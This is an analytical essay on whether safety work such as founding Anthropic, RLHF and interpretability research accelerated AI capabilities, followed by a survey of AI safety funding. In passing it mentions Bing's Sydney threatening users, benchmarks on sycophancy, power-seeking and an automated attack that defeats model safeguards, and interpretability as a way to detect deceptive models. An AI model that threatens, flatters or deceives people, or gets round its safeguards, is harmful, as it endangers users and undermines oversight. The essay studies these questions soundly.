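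Some ideas spread more slowly. Chain-of-thought prompting, or having a model write out its reasoning before it answers, makes models noticeably more capable. According to the forum post *Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve*, a small circle of people around the text game AI Dungeon knew about it for a few years before it spread widely. The post attributes the delay to the small number of researchers at the cutting edge and the weak commercial pressure before ChatGPT. Under those conditions, researchers can take a long time to make a discovery that looks obvious afterwards.

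If one of the leading US AI companies shut down today, another would probably match its work within months. In the passage that StanislavKrym quotes, Amodei writes that these companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models, and they are even closer to one another. But fear of AI played a part in starting DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, so we can't assume that these companies would have existed to do the work without safety-minded people.

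A fair count also has to leave out what other companies learned from them. Chinese developers, for example, have trained models on the outputs of American ones. Roger Dearnaley, commenting on StanislavKrym's post, thinks the Chinese developers started to fall behind once Anthropic and OpenAI made this kind of copying harder. A company that is now six months behind the leader might have taken much longer to reach the same point if it had no leader to copy.

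To judge whether less careful people would have taken over, we can look at what happens when a careful company steps back. Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its models for autonomous weapons or domestic surveillance, and the Pentagon cut its use of them. Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows* describes how OpenAI announced a deal hours later to supply models for classified networks. OpenAI says it shares many of Anthropic's concerns, but critics think its agreement leaves broad room for surveillance. However, OpenAI already had a model to sell, which made replacing Anthropic as a supplier much easier than replacing an inventor would be.

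### Small additions

Most people who work on AI safety, or pay for it, have never founded an AI company. The effect of their money on the pace of AI is probably tiny. Suppose the world spends $100 billion a year on capabilities and $1 billion on safety, and a safety dollar speeds up capabilities a tenth as much as a capabilities dollar. The speed-up is then

($1 billion × 0.1) / $100 billion = 0.1 percent,

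or about one day in three years.

Investment in AI has since passed $600 billion a year, while $1 billion is still roughly what Coefficient Giving expects to commit in 2026. With those figures, the speed-up is 0.017 percent, or a little over four hours in three years. If only half of the $600 billion makes models stronger and the rest pays for serving customers, the speed-up is nearly nine hours. Even if a safety dollar sped up AI as much as any other dollar, three years of progress would arrive less than two days early, using the full $600 billion.

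At McAleese's rate of one percentage point of risk for each year of alignment research, losing four hours raises risk by about 0.0005 points. Three years of safety spending would need to reduce risk only very slightly to offset that.

The tenth is an assumption, and the true figure probably varies a lot between methods. Still, Paul Christiano reaches a similar conclusion without a formula. He expects "incidental capabilities progress from safety research" to be a small part of the total, because safety researchers are a small fraction of the field and aren't trying to speed it up.

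*Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve* objects that the effects add up if every researcher reasons this way. The sum already allows for that, since it counts the whole billion. The post's other objection is that progress builds on earlier progress, so a small push now could bring a dangerous system forward by a lot. A commenter who had worked on alignment at DeepMind replied that compounding doesn't change the date. If capabilities, C, grow in proportion to their current level, then

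dC/dt = kC,

where k is the growth rate. A discovery that the rest of the field would have needed a month to match then brings every later milestone forward by one month. The lead in capabilities keeps growing, but the lead in time stays at a month.

The commenter is right, and the same holds whenever the pace of progress depends only on how capable AI already is. If the pace also rises for outside reasons, such as a growing supply of chips, the lead in time shrinks, because the field then makes what used to be a month's progress in less than a month. The lead grows only if the discovery also speeds up later progress, for instance by attracting investors.

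### Why the sum does not cover founding a company

Starting a leading AI developer can change the growth rate k itself. If the new company and the rivals it provokes raise k by 10 percent, ten years of progress take just over nine, and AI arrives about eleven months earlier.

The spending sum leaves this out. Anthropic's first investment round raised $124 million in 2021. If all of that went to capabilities, and the rest of the world spent $100 billion that year, the sum gives a speed-up of less than half a day. But the round helped create a company that then attracted many times as much money from other people and gave OpenAI and Google a new competitor to respond to.

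Revenue gives some idea of how much that competitor matters. Todd finds in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that OpenAI's revenue has grown three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic's about tenfold. The leading companies' combined revenue, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025, and at an annual rate of eightfold in 2026 up to the time he wrote. The total grows faster as Anthropic makes up more of it. The companies can spend the extra revenue on computing power, which helps them build better models and earn more.

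These figures overstate what founding Anthropic added. A business that pays for Claude might have bought a competitor's model instead, and investors could have put their money into OpenAI or Google. If Anthropic's founders had stayed at OpenAI, they might have made it stronger and kept the leading researchers together in one company, or they might have argued about safety for longer and slowed it down. We can't tell from revenue which would have happened, and revenue is only loosely related to what the models can do.

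### METR's assessment of Anthropic

There is now better evidence about how fast Anthropic is moving. From 12 August to 29 October 2026, METR staff worked at the company to learn how much AI was speeding up its research. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), they put in the equivalent of about two and a half full-time jobs. They held around fifteen interviews and examined internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, staff numbers and the use of AI. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free access to its models.

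METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that Anthropic is probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. The main measure is the company's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Since October 2025 the score has risen 1.9 times as fast as in the earlier period, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other analyses of the data give figures from 1.1 to 2.9.

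Unreleased models account for part of the finding. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone looking only at Anthropic's public models could see one jump, at Claude Mythos, and otherwise a steady pace.

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause the acceleration. It guesses that AI accounts for about 80 percent of the current speed-up, though other causes probably contributed in late 2025. AI can't yet do the most important parts of model training without people.

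Anthropic had the right to redact anything that wasn't public, and it removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. The redactions cover estimates of algorithmic progress, forecasts, and details of what might hold research back. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, but readers can't check the analysis behind this finding. Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divides its compute between capabilities and safety, which would have helped show how differently a safety-minded company behaves.

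Anthropic said it wanted to remove information "that could accelerate other AI developers". If the information could do that, Anthropic knows things its rivals don't yet know, and some of its work would have taken them longer. But companies routinely overrate their secrets, and Anthropic was about to sell shares to the public, which gave it a reason to make its secrets sound valuable.

METR compared Anthropic with its own past, so the comparison doesn't show what would have happened if the company didn't exist. When METR included models from all developers, the acceleration fell to 1.4 times. Anthropic may be speeding up more than other developers, but METR also suggests that the company's earlier scores may have been too low, or that it tunes its models less to benchmarks than others do. The gap is therefore poor evidence that Anthropic leads the acceleration.

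The report also helps in judging how much individual researchers matter. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but not on this project, estimates in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) how much extra research labour it takes to double the pace of progress. Capabilities depend on training compute multiplied by how efficiently software uses it. If each normally contributes half of the growth and only software speeds up, software has to improve three times as fast to double the overall growth rate. Cotra uses a range of two to three times.

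She then assumes that researchers' labour matters about as much as the compute for their experiments, so software progress rises with the square root of labour. Anthropic would therefore need four to nine times as much labour. Because researchers use up the easy ideas first, she raises this to about ten times, close to the twelvefold gain that Anthropic's staff informally report.

The same calculation, run backwards, gives a rough estimate of how much safety-minded people sped up progress. Suppose one in ten researchers at AI developers is there because of concern about safety, and nobody would have replaced them. Without them, labour would fall by 10 percent, software progress by about 5 percent and total progress by about 2.6 percent. Three years of progress would take four weeks longer. That is far more than the few hours estimated for spending, but much less than some critics have in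 mind. However, the calculation treats everyone as an average researcher, so it doesn't capture the greater influence of the people who chose to build GPT-3.

### The six-week delay

Anthropic has also deliberately delayed its next model. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that the delay applies to pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from a huge body of data, and could last longer than six weeks. The company wanted time to improve the model's alignment and to protect its weights, the numbers that encode what it has learned, from theft.

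Lifland's median estimate is that dangerous capabilities would be delayed by two to three days, though he thinks this is slightly too low. That is only about one day for every sixteen that training is delayed. Anthropic's researchers can apply what they learn during the delay once training begins. At the doubled pace METR measured, six weeks of work would produce about as much progress as twelve weeks used to.

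Anthropic's 14-day wait before using new models for capabilities research is shorter, but it interferes with the research itself. If the company kept this policy the whole time AI was taking over AI research, Lifland expects it would delay the full automation of that research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks.

One commenter on StanislavKrym's post asked whether Anthropic had just finished a round of pretraining and would have turned to other work anyway. If so, the delay set it back even less. Dearnaley pointed out that the company is also moving a significant number of researchers from capabilities to safety, which an estimate based only on the pretraining delay leaves out.

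The delay is only two or three days because Anthropic's own continuing research makes up most of the lost time. If the company had never existed, that research would be missing too, and the length of the delay would depend on its rivals. The estimate therefore doesn't show that Anthropic makes almost no difference to the pace of AI.

### Careful developers at the front

Even if safety-minded founders sped up AI, they may have made it safer. Amodei argues that the danger depends on how well developers train their models, test them and guard against misuse. He also thinks the "race to the top" makes the overall risk lower than it would be if Anthropic didn't exist. People make a similar case for DeepMind and OpenAI, arguing that AGI would otherwise have come from a financial firm or an ordinary technology giant.

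Dearnaley illustrates this with hypothetical numbers. Suppose things have an 80 percent chance of going well if Anthropic develops the most powerful AI quickly and 60 percent if anyone else does, and that Anthropic has a one-in-three chance of getting there first if it competes. Competing then improves the odds of a good outcome by 6.7 percentage points (a third of 20). At McAleese's rate of one point a year, that would justify bringing AI forward by more than six years. If Anthropic getting there first improves the odds by only one point instead of 20, competing adds a third of a point, which would justify only four months.

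So the defence depends heavily on how much safer the careful company is, and competition can change that. Earlier in 2026, according to Axios, Anthropic narrowed the conditions under which it would hold back a dangerous model. Its revised policy promises delay only "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead". Max Tegmark, who founded the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, told Axios that all the AI companies "succumb to the incentives". He thinks the race might not have escalated if the companies had pushed to turn their voluntary promises into law.

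The November delay fits the revised policy fairly well. Anthropic had just released one of the strongest public models, and Dearnaley suspects it had become less worried about Chinese competitors. A company that is cautious when it is ahead is better than one that is never cautious, but it may stop being cautious in a close race, when caution matters most.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, similarly objects that Anthropic encourages others to race by racing to build superintelligence itself, and he considers even its safety standards woefully inadequate. He adds that a company can set an example from second place. Amodei agrees that this works to some extent, though less powerfully. If so, a careful developer could get part of the benefit without advancing the frontier, but it would need enough revenue to stay close behind.

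### What would settle the matter

Dated internal records would help most. If Google's documents from 2021 and 2022 show a team preparing to release a chatbot, OpenAI probably moved the date by months. If they show that Google's leaders meant to keep the technology to themselves, OpenAI could have moved it by years. Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI has already made emails of this kind public. Mowshowitz endorses a proposal by the journalist Kelsey Piper for Congress to subpoena Anthropic, which could give lawmakers the evidence METR had to leave out.

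METR could repeat its assessment at OpenAI, Google and a Chinese developer. If they all sped up at about the same time without learning from one another, it would be hard to blame any one company. If the others sped up only after copying Anthropic's methods, the delay would show roughly how far ahead Anthropic had been. Separately, the check on compute that Anthropic dropped would help show whether careful leaders behave differently, especially if outsiders repeated it after the company lost its lead.

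The best remaining evidence about DeepMind's first investment may be the memories of the other investors its founders approached. If several were ready to invest as much as Thiel did, the delay without him would have been short.

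## How much does safety research improve AI capabilities?

The estimate that three years of safety spending bring AI forward by only a few hours is based on the assumption that a dollar spent on safety speeds up capabilities a tenth as much as a dollar spent on capabilities. The debate over the true figure has mostly been about training models on human feedback, which helped produce ChatGPT, and interpretability, the study of what happens inside a neural network.

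### Training on human feedback

In reinforcement learning, an AI system learns by trial and error. It acts, receives a numerical reward, and adjusts itself to get more. Someone has to write the rule that calculates the reward, which is easy for a video game with a score but hard for a task like scrambling an egg. A badly written rule can reward behaviour that nobody wanted.

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues proposed learning the reward function from people instead of writing it by hand. They hoped this would help with alignment.

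In their method, a person watches two clips of the system's behaviour, each one or two seconds long, and picks the better one. A second neural network, the reward model, learns to predict these choices. If it gives the clips total rewards of r(A) and r(B), the predicted probability that a person prefers clip A is

1 / (1 + e^(r(B) − r(A))).

If A and B have equal rewards, the predicted probability that a person prefers A is 50 percent, and if A's reward is one point higher, it is 73 percent. The system then trains using scores from the reward model, which can score far more behaviour than any person has time to watch. People judged less than 1 percent of what the system did, and it learned to do a backflip from about an hour of their time.

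Christiano saw this work on reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) as a first step. In *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (2023), he recalls that before 2017 most machine-learning researchers he talked to thought human judgments were too expensive to train on, so they had little interest in the harder problem of supervising AI whose work people can't easily judge. Geoffrey Irving joined OpenAI in 2017 to work on human feedback and then on debate, in which AI systems argue in front of a human judge. His team completed its first project with language models in 2019.

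### The InstructGPT experiment

GPT-3 had learned only to predict the next word of a text. If someone asked it for a story, it might respond with a list of similar requests. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, turned it into a model called InstructGPT in three steps, with the help of about 40 contractors:

1. The contractors wrote good answers to prompts, and the researchers trained GPT-3 to imitate them. This step used about 13,000 prompts.
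2. The contractors ranked between four and nine of the model's answers to each prompt, and a reward model learned to predict the rankings. This step used 33,000 prompts.
3. The model answered another 31,000 prompts and adjusted itself to earn a higher reward. It lost some reward for drifting too far from the model produced in the first step, which made it harder to exploit mistakes in the reward model.

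The contractors preferred answers from a version of InstructGPT with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network) to answers from GPT-3, which had 175 billion. When both models had 175 billion, the contractors preferred InstructGPT's answers 85 percent of the time. They still preferred them 71 percent of the time when the researchers gave GPT-3 examples of following instructions in its prompt.

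InstructGPT models were safer than GPT-3 in some ways but not others. On tasks where the answer should come only from a supplied text, they made up information 21 percent of the time, compared with 41 percent for GPT-3. They produced about 25 percent less toxic text when asked to be respectful, but they were no less biased. They also usually followed harmful instructions, and they produced more toxic text than GPT-3 when asked for it.

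Whether capabilities improved depends on the measure. Scores fell on some standard tests of reading comprehension and translation, a loss that researchers call an alignment tax. Ouyang and colleagues recovered most of it by mixing some of GPT-3's original training back in. Those tests alone would show no spillover. But customers had a much more useful product, and training the largest version took less than 2 percent of the computing that GPT-3 had needed. The team concluded that, for its customers' tasks, money spent on aligning existing models brought more improvement than the same amount spent on larger ones.

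### ChatGPT and the argument about its effect

OpenAI (2022) trained ChatGPT with the same methods, and added conversations in which trainers played both the user and the assistant. The underlying model finished training in early 2022, but OpenAI did not release ChatGPT until that November. The bank UBS estimated that it had about 100 million monthly users by January. Human feedback has since become a standard part of training. *From Tokens To Agents* (2026), a guide for researchers, says that developers now often use millions of example answers in the first step, many of them written by AI.

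Two months after ChatGPT came out, Christiano wrote that RLHF was "just not that important to the bottom line right now". He thought that imitating good answers, the first of the three steps, worked nearly as well as the full process, and that other people would have developed the rest anyway. He also thought the research had benefits, because more ambitious alignment methods use the same techniques and researchers can learn how human feedback fails only if someone has built a system trained with it.

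He added that without RLHF, people would underestimate AI for longer, and progress would be more abrupt once they noticed. *Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve* objects that drawing out a model's hidden abilities speeds up AI just as discovering new ones does.

Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum where Christiano's post appeared, was baffled by the claim about the bottom line. Their exchange in the comments is the most detailed attempt to quantify the spillover. Habryka thought RLHF was the only substantial difference between GPT-3 and ChatGPT, and guessed that ChatGPT had the same effect as $10 billion of extra investment in capabilities. Christiano thought ChatGPT succeeded because it was conversational and easy to use, and because few people had noticed how good language models had become.

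Habryka and Christiano were closer on the numbers than they first seemed. Habryka put total AI investment in 2023 at $200 billion to $500 billion, so his $10 billion was an increase of 2 to 5 percent. Christiano guessed that such an increase could bring AGI forward by one or two weeks, or by less than a week if it lasted only a year. He thought that not releasing ChatGPT would have delayed AGI by one to four weeks. Habryka expected the new money to go more directly toward AGI than most AI spending, and so to have three to five times the effect.

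Christiano's highest figure is four weeks. At McAleese's rate of one percentage point of risk per year, four weeks would add 0.08 points, and even five times as long would add only about 0.4. On either figure, research on human feedback did more good than harm if it lowered the risk by more than that amount. In a footnote added later, Christiano guessed that his own work on RLHF and early language models from 2017 to 2020 had brought powerful AI forward by only a few days.

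The evidence on whether imitation would have done as well is poor. Christiano compared two OpenAI models from 2022, text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003, and found the second, which was trained with reinforcement learning, only modestly better. But OpenAI had trained the first on answers that human reviewers rated highly, so it had also benefited from human feedback. The two may also have differed in their other training data. Habryka pointed to Microsoft's Bing chatbot, known as Sydney, which threatened some of its users in February 2023. He considered the chatbot commercially unviable and took this as proof that RLHF mattered, but the claim that Microsoft had not used RLHF was only an outsider's guess.

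It is also hard to say who else would have developed RLHF. Habryka noted that no other company focused on capabilities had developed it by the time ChatGPT came out, except Anthropic, where many of the same people worked. DeepMind had trained a chatbot, Sparrow, with human feedback by September 2022, but Irving, who had moved there, helped lead the work. Christiano thinks John Schulman, whose team built ChatGPT, would have come up with RLHF or something equally good. Habryka replied that Schulman cared about safety too, and might have held back if someone had convinced him RLHF would speed up commercial AI.

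Both men's estimates predate the reasoning models that developers began to release in late 2024. Reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a computer can check, such as those in mathematics and programming, made these models much more capable. The method doesn't need human preferences, but the teams that worked on RLHF had already built tools for applying reinforcement learning to large language models, and their experience may have saved others some time. This is a reason to think the spillover was larger than Christiano's estimate of a few weeks, though it could have amounted to years only if everyone else had been very slow.

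### Interpretability and new architectures

Interpretability researchers try to work out how a network produces its answers, partly so they can tell whether a model is deceiving people. The same understanding could help someone design a better network, and it has done so in at least one case.

Most language models are transformers, which use a mechanism called attention to compare each word with all the earlier ones. Doubling the length of a text therefore roughly quadruples the number of comparisons. Researchers at Anthropic identified parts of transformers, which they named induction heads, that find an earlier occurrence of the current word and predict the word that followed it. If "Harry Potter" appears early in a text, an induction head makes "Potter" more likely after the next "Harry". The researchers argued that induction heads may account for most of a model's ability to learn from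 its prompt.

In *Hungry Hungry Hippos*, Fu, Dao and colleagues (2022) used the finding to improve a rival design, the state space model, which reads a text in order and keeps a running summary. Its computation grows almost in proportion to the text's length, but it was worse at language. The team gave small models two tests based on the research on induction heads. The models had to recall the symbol that followed a special marker in one test, and which value went with which key in the other.

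| Design | Recall after a marker | Recall by key | Perplexity on web text |
|---|---|---|---|
| S4D (older state space model) | 35.6% | 86.0% | 24.9 |
| Gated State Spaces (older state space model) | 6.8% | 78.0% | 24.0 |
| H3 (the new design) | 100% | 99.8% | 21.0 |
| Attention | 100% | 100% | 20.6 |

Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts the next word, so lower is better. The older designs failed in ways that suggested they could not remember what followed a particular event or compare distant words. The team built H3 to do both, and it nearly matched the transformer. A hybrid of H3 and two attention layers beat the transformer with a perplexity of 19.6, and larger hybrids generated text 2.4 times faster.

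The influence is unusually easy to trace. Hyena, a successor to H3, credits the same line of interpretability research, and *Zoology* (2023), a paper on efficient language models, cites H3, Hyena and the interpretability research. But tests of whether a model can recall an item by its key are older than the research on induction heads, so the team might have found the weakness without Anthropic's help.

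*Interpretability Externalities Case Study*, a forum post about H3, predicted that the design would have little effect on when powerful AI arrives. Lawrence Chan, an alignment researcher, commented that he knew of no capability gain from interpretability that had lasted as models grew. That claim is less clear today. In late 2023 Dao and Albert Gu released Mamba, which borrows part of its structure from H3, and companies such as Nvidia and IBM have since built language models that combine Mamba layers with attention. But most of the other work Mamba builds on did not draw on safety research, so interpretability deserves only a small part of the credit.

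The answer also depends on what counts as interpretability. In *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, Christopher Potts of Stanford counts informal studies of how attention mechanisms behave, which he says have led to "numerous fundamental improvements". By that definition, the spillover into capabilities is large, but much of the research was never meant for safety.

### Whether to publish interpretability research

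*Should we publish mechanistic interpretability research?* (Hobbhahn and Chan, 2023) describes three ways interpretability could advance capabilities. A finding might directly improve a model. It might give someone else an idea, as happened with H3. Better tools might also let developers see sooner whether a training run is working, and so try more ideas.

Hobbhahn and Chan expect the methods most useful for alignment to be the most useful for capabilities too. The lack of spillover so far may therefore mean only that interpretability doesn't work very well yet. One researcher they consulted thinks that people will need to understand language models well enough to write one by hand about as good as GPT-2 before they can detect deception. He expects that anyone who understood them that well could make them much more capable.

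They suggest that researchers match the audience to the risk, first showing a potentially dangerous finding to a few people they trust and publishing a safer one on a specialist forum, as a preprint or at a conference. A few findings probably account for most of the effect in either direction, so a researcher who has published five minor results without harm has learned little about the danger of publishing a major one.

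If researchers keep their work secret, others can't check it or build on it, and newcomers can't use it to find jobs. Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, thinks the choice of projects matters more than the choice of which results to publish. He wants a large academic field, and believes that trying to foresee every indirect effect on capabilities would paralyse it. Stephen Casper, another researcher, says that if work is too risky to publish, it may often be better not to do it. He also points out that many interpretability techniques make networks less capable.

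A commenter on the H3 case study was more pessimistic. He argued that any general insight will mostly help capabilities, because they are easier to improve than alignment and more people work on them. He wanted researchers to concentrate on models' values instead. Another commenter replied that if there are already many ways to improve capabilities, one more may add nothing, while a single workable idea could help alignment a great deal. This is a good reply if interpretability produces such ideas. In 2023, the first commenter could think of only one new alignment method that had come from it.

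Anthropic generally withholds its capabilities research but still publishes about induction heads. In 2026 it introduced HeadVis, a tool that helps people find these heads, in its Transformer Circuits Thread. The company presumably thinks the benefits of this work outweigh any help it gives competitors.

### The Safetywashing study

Single cases can't show how common spillover is. *Safetywashing*, by Ren and colleagues, examines more broadly whether safety benchmarks measure something different from capabilities.

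The study put models' scores on 12 capabilities benchmarks, covering subjects such as mathematics, medicine and common sense, on a common scale. It then calculated a capabilities score for each model using principal component analysis, a statistical method that finds the weighted sum of the 12 scores that varies most from model to model. For the 26 chat models in the study, this sum captured about 71 percent of the variation in the 12 benchmark scores.

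Next they ranked the models by capabilities score and by each safety benchmark, and calculated the correlation between the capabilities ranking and each safety ranking. A correlation of 100 percent means the order is the same, 0 means the rankings are unrelated, and −100 percent means the order is reversed. A higher safety score means a safer model on every benchmark, so a negative correlation means that more capable models tend to be less safe.

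| Safety benchmark | What a high score means | Correlation with capabilities |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Answers questions about long texts | 88.8% |
| ETHICS | Recognises everyday moral norms | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoids common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Gives answers people would prefer | 78.7% |
| Discrim-Eval | Treats people alike regardless of age, gender or race | 33.2% |
| GCG | Resists an automated attack on its safeguards | −28.4% |
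| MACHIAVELLI | Avoids harm and power-seeking in text games | −49.9% |
| Sycophancy | Doesn't just repeat the user's opinion | −66.8% |
| WMDP (biosecurity) | Lacks knowledge useful for biological weapons | −87.5% |

Ren and colleagues found that around half of the safety benchmarks they examined correlated strongly with capabilities. Capabilities benchmarks have an average correlation of 67.5 percent with one another, so the first four safety benchmarks on the list are hard to tell apart from them. The list includes QuALITY because researchers use it to study how people could supervise AI that knows more than they do.

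How strongly safety correlates with capabilities can depend on how safety is measured. For example, the Brier score is a common measure of calibration, which is how well a model's confidence matches how often it is right. The score has a correlation of 95.5 percent with accuracy because it rewards accuracy as well as calibration. A measure of calibration error alone has a correlation of 20.1 percent with accuracy.

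These figures compare finished models, which differ mainly in training compute, so they don't show that safety research improved capabilities. TruthfulQA's correlation with training compute is 83.1 percent, slightly higher than its correlation with the capabilities score. The simplest explanation is that larger models store more factual information and so avoid more misconceptions, whether or not anyone has worked on truthfulness.

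To find out what a method does, researchers have to apply it to one model and compare the results before and after. For example, InstructGPT gave truthful and informative answers on TruthfulQA about twice as often as GPT-3, while its scores on several capabilities tests fell slightly. Truthfulness improved without a gain in capabilities, even though the two rise together across many models. Ren and colleagues used a multiple-choice version of TruthfulQA, so the results aren't strictly comparable.

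A low correlation doesn't rule out spillover either. A defence against attacks might leave a model's abilities unchanged but lead a hospital to buy the model. The weaker correlations are also imprecise. With 26 models, a measured correlation of 33 percent is compatible with a true value from about −6 to 64 percent. Several of the models are closely related, which makes the uncertainty larger.

Ren and others followed the study in 2025 with MASK, a benchmark that separates honesty from accuracy. It tests whether a model will contradict its previously stated beliefs under pressure. Larger models were more accurate but not more honest, which fits the earlier explanation of TruthfulQA's high correlation. The 2024 correlations are probably out of date, because today's best models get nearly full marks on many of the 12 capabilities benchmarks and correlations can change as models improve. ImageNet-A,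 a set of pictures chosen to fool image-recognition models, may once have measured something other than ordinary accuracy, but by the time of the study the two had a 97.9 percent correlation.

### A rule for judging a project

Hendrycks and Mazeika's *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* proposes that researchers measure how much their method improves a safety score, and then how much it improves general capabilities, such as accuracy in recognising images or success in games. The method should make a model safer than it would have become by default. More cautious researchers should aim for almost no gain in capabilities.

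Suppose that models usually gain 0.8 points on a safety test for each point they gain in capabilities. One method adds four safety points and one capabilities point, which puts it 3.2 safety points above the trend. Another adds four safety points and five capabilities points, which is exactly on the trend, so it makes the model safer but no more than ordinary progress would.

Hendrycks and Mazeika answer three objections. Some researchers say they need more capable models to study future dangers. Hendrycks and Mazeika reply that plenty of neglected safety problems don't require such models, and that other people will build them anyway. Some companies say they must stay ahead because their motives are the purest. Hendrycks and Mazeika doubt that anyone can count on keeping a large lead, and think more safety research may be a better use of the money. The last objection, which is close to Dai's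 argument about legible problems, is that safety work creates false confidence and leads to earlier deployment. They accept this as a future danger, but noted in 2022 that many companies didn't yet have a safety team that could create such confidence.

The rule is good at identifying capabilities projects that are labeled as safety research. It would not have identified InstructGPT, which improved on several safety measures, did worse on capabilities tests, and led to the most successful AI product of its time. The paper that proposes the rule warns about training on users' preferences, but the two measurements it recommends would have missed most of InstructGPT's effect. Researchers also need to measure how much more people will use or pay for the model.

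The rule also doesn't account for how large the effects are. A method that easily passes but solves a trivial problem is worth less than one that prevents a catastrophe but speeds up AI development by a week.

### Spillover and adoption

Some researchers think a certain amount of spillover is desirable, because companies won't adopt a safety method that makes their products worse. Ouyang and colleagues write, "Any technique with a high tax might not see adoption." Customers preferred InstructGPT, which gave OpenAI a strong reason to use it. Christiano adds that if alignment researchers avoided everything that makes AI useful, they might gain no engineering experience and would then struggle to put their ideas into practice when it mattered.

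This is a strong argument for keeping the burden of safety low, but a method can impose little burden without making a model more capable. Hobbhahn and Chan mention SoLU, a change to the network's design that made it easier to interpret with almost no loss of performance. A company might adopt something like that to satisfy a regulator or avoid a scandal. Spillover into capabilities is necessary only when a method is burdensome and nobody requires it, and in that case a law could get companies to adopt it without speeding up capabilities.

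### How to measure the effect

A developer could replace many of these guesses with an experiment. The developer would take partly trained models of several sizes and finish training each one in three ways, with the safety method, with the best simple alternative, and with neither. If the safety method were human feedback, the alternative would be training the model to imitate good answers. Because all three versions would start from the same model, the comparison would avoid the doubts about text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003. The developer would then test each version for safety and capabilities, and let customers try the versions without knowing which was which.

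The next step is to turn any gain in capabilities into time. Suppose the method improves a model as much as 10 percent more training compute would. If training compute multiplied by the efficiency of software normally grows tenfold a year, the time gained is

log(1.1) / log(10) = 0.041 years,

or about 15 days. That head start lasts only until other people would have found the method themselves. What remains afterwards comes from the extra money and talent that the method attracted in the meantime.

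This last part is the hardest to measure and, judging by ChatGPT, may be the largest. Customer trials can show which version people prefer, but not whether they would otherwise have bought a rival's model or nothing at all. To find that out, researchers would need sales records from several companies and internal documents showing when each began work on its own version of the method.

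## Where the money, people and papers have gone

A grant adds most where few others would have funded the work, so donors need to know what the field already funds. Nobody keeps complete accounts of this, and grant records, staff counts and conference papers each cover only part of AI safety. A subject that appears often in one of these sources can be almost absent from another.

### How fast grants have grown

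One estimate puts worldwide spending on AI safety in 2017 at about $9 million. *A Genealogy of AI Safety* (2026), a history of the field based on 323 documented events, puts Open Philanthropy's technical grants alone at $43.2 million that year. Most of the gap comes from a $30 million grant to OpenAI, which the history counts entirely in 2017 although it covered three years. The lower estimate probably excludes the grant, since one year's instalment was larger than the whole estimate. Excluding it is defensible because most of OpenAI's work was on capabilities.

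The field is far larger now. Coefficient Giving (called Open Philanthropy until November 2025) committed $168 million to technical safety, security and fieldbuilding in 2024 and $351 million in 2025. It expects to commit more than $1 billion in 2026. In August 2026 alone it committed $352 million, slightly more than in all of 2025.

Some of the money committed in 2026 will pay for work in 2028 or later. Redwood Research, for example, will receive more than $70 million over two years, and Epoch AI will receive $68 million over three.

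Forecasts of giving have also been poor. In March 2026, Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) warned that the foundation's AI giving might not increase dramatically that year, because it would put long-term growth first if it had to choose. Six months later, the foundation expected its giving to almost triple.

### The main funders

Manifund, which runs a platform for small grants, also publishes a guide to the field's funders. These are its estimates as of 1 November 2026:

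| Funder | Given in 2025 | Expected for 2026 | What it mainly supports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $409M | $1,000M | Technical research, security, policy and training |
| OpenAI Foundation | $0 | $250M | Defences against biological and cyber threats, model safety, young people |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60M | $200M | Grants it recommends to large donors |
| Macroscopic | $30M | $100M | Preventing misuse, AI welfare, cooperation between AI systems |
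| Astralis Foundation | Not published | $100M | Safety and policy work in Asia and Europe |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35M | $64M | Restrictions on AI, and good uses of it |
| Lightcone Commons | $0 | $45M | Projects that evaluators recommend to a group of donors |
| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | $15M | $40M | Urgent gaps |
| Schmidt Sciences | $10M | $20M | University research |
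| BlueDot Impact | About $0 | $11M | Small projects and career changes |
| GTR AI Safety Fund | Not published | $10M | Individuals and new organisations |
| Manifund | $6M | $8M | Projects on its public platform |
| Transformative AI Fund | $1.2M | $4M | Early-stage research and policy projects |
| **Total** | **$566M** | **$1,852M** | |

Coefficient Giving accounts for 72 percent of the 2025 total and 54 percent of the 2026 total. Its share falls even though its giving more than doubles, because the other funders expect their giving to grow faster.

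Funding is slightly more concentrated than these percentages show. Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, provide most of Coefficient Giving's money. Moskovitz is also paying $29 million of the $63 million that the Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended in its main 2026 round, and he planned to put about $5 million into the first round of Lightcone Commons. If he and Tuna changed their minds about AI safety, or about one kind of work within it, no other donor in the table could replace their funding.

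The total roughly triples between 2025 and 2026, but part of that increase comes from funders that gave nothing in 2025 or didn't publish a figure. Combined giving by the eight funders with recorded giving in both years grows to about two and a half times its 2025 level.

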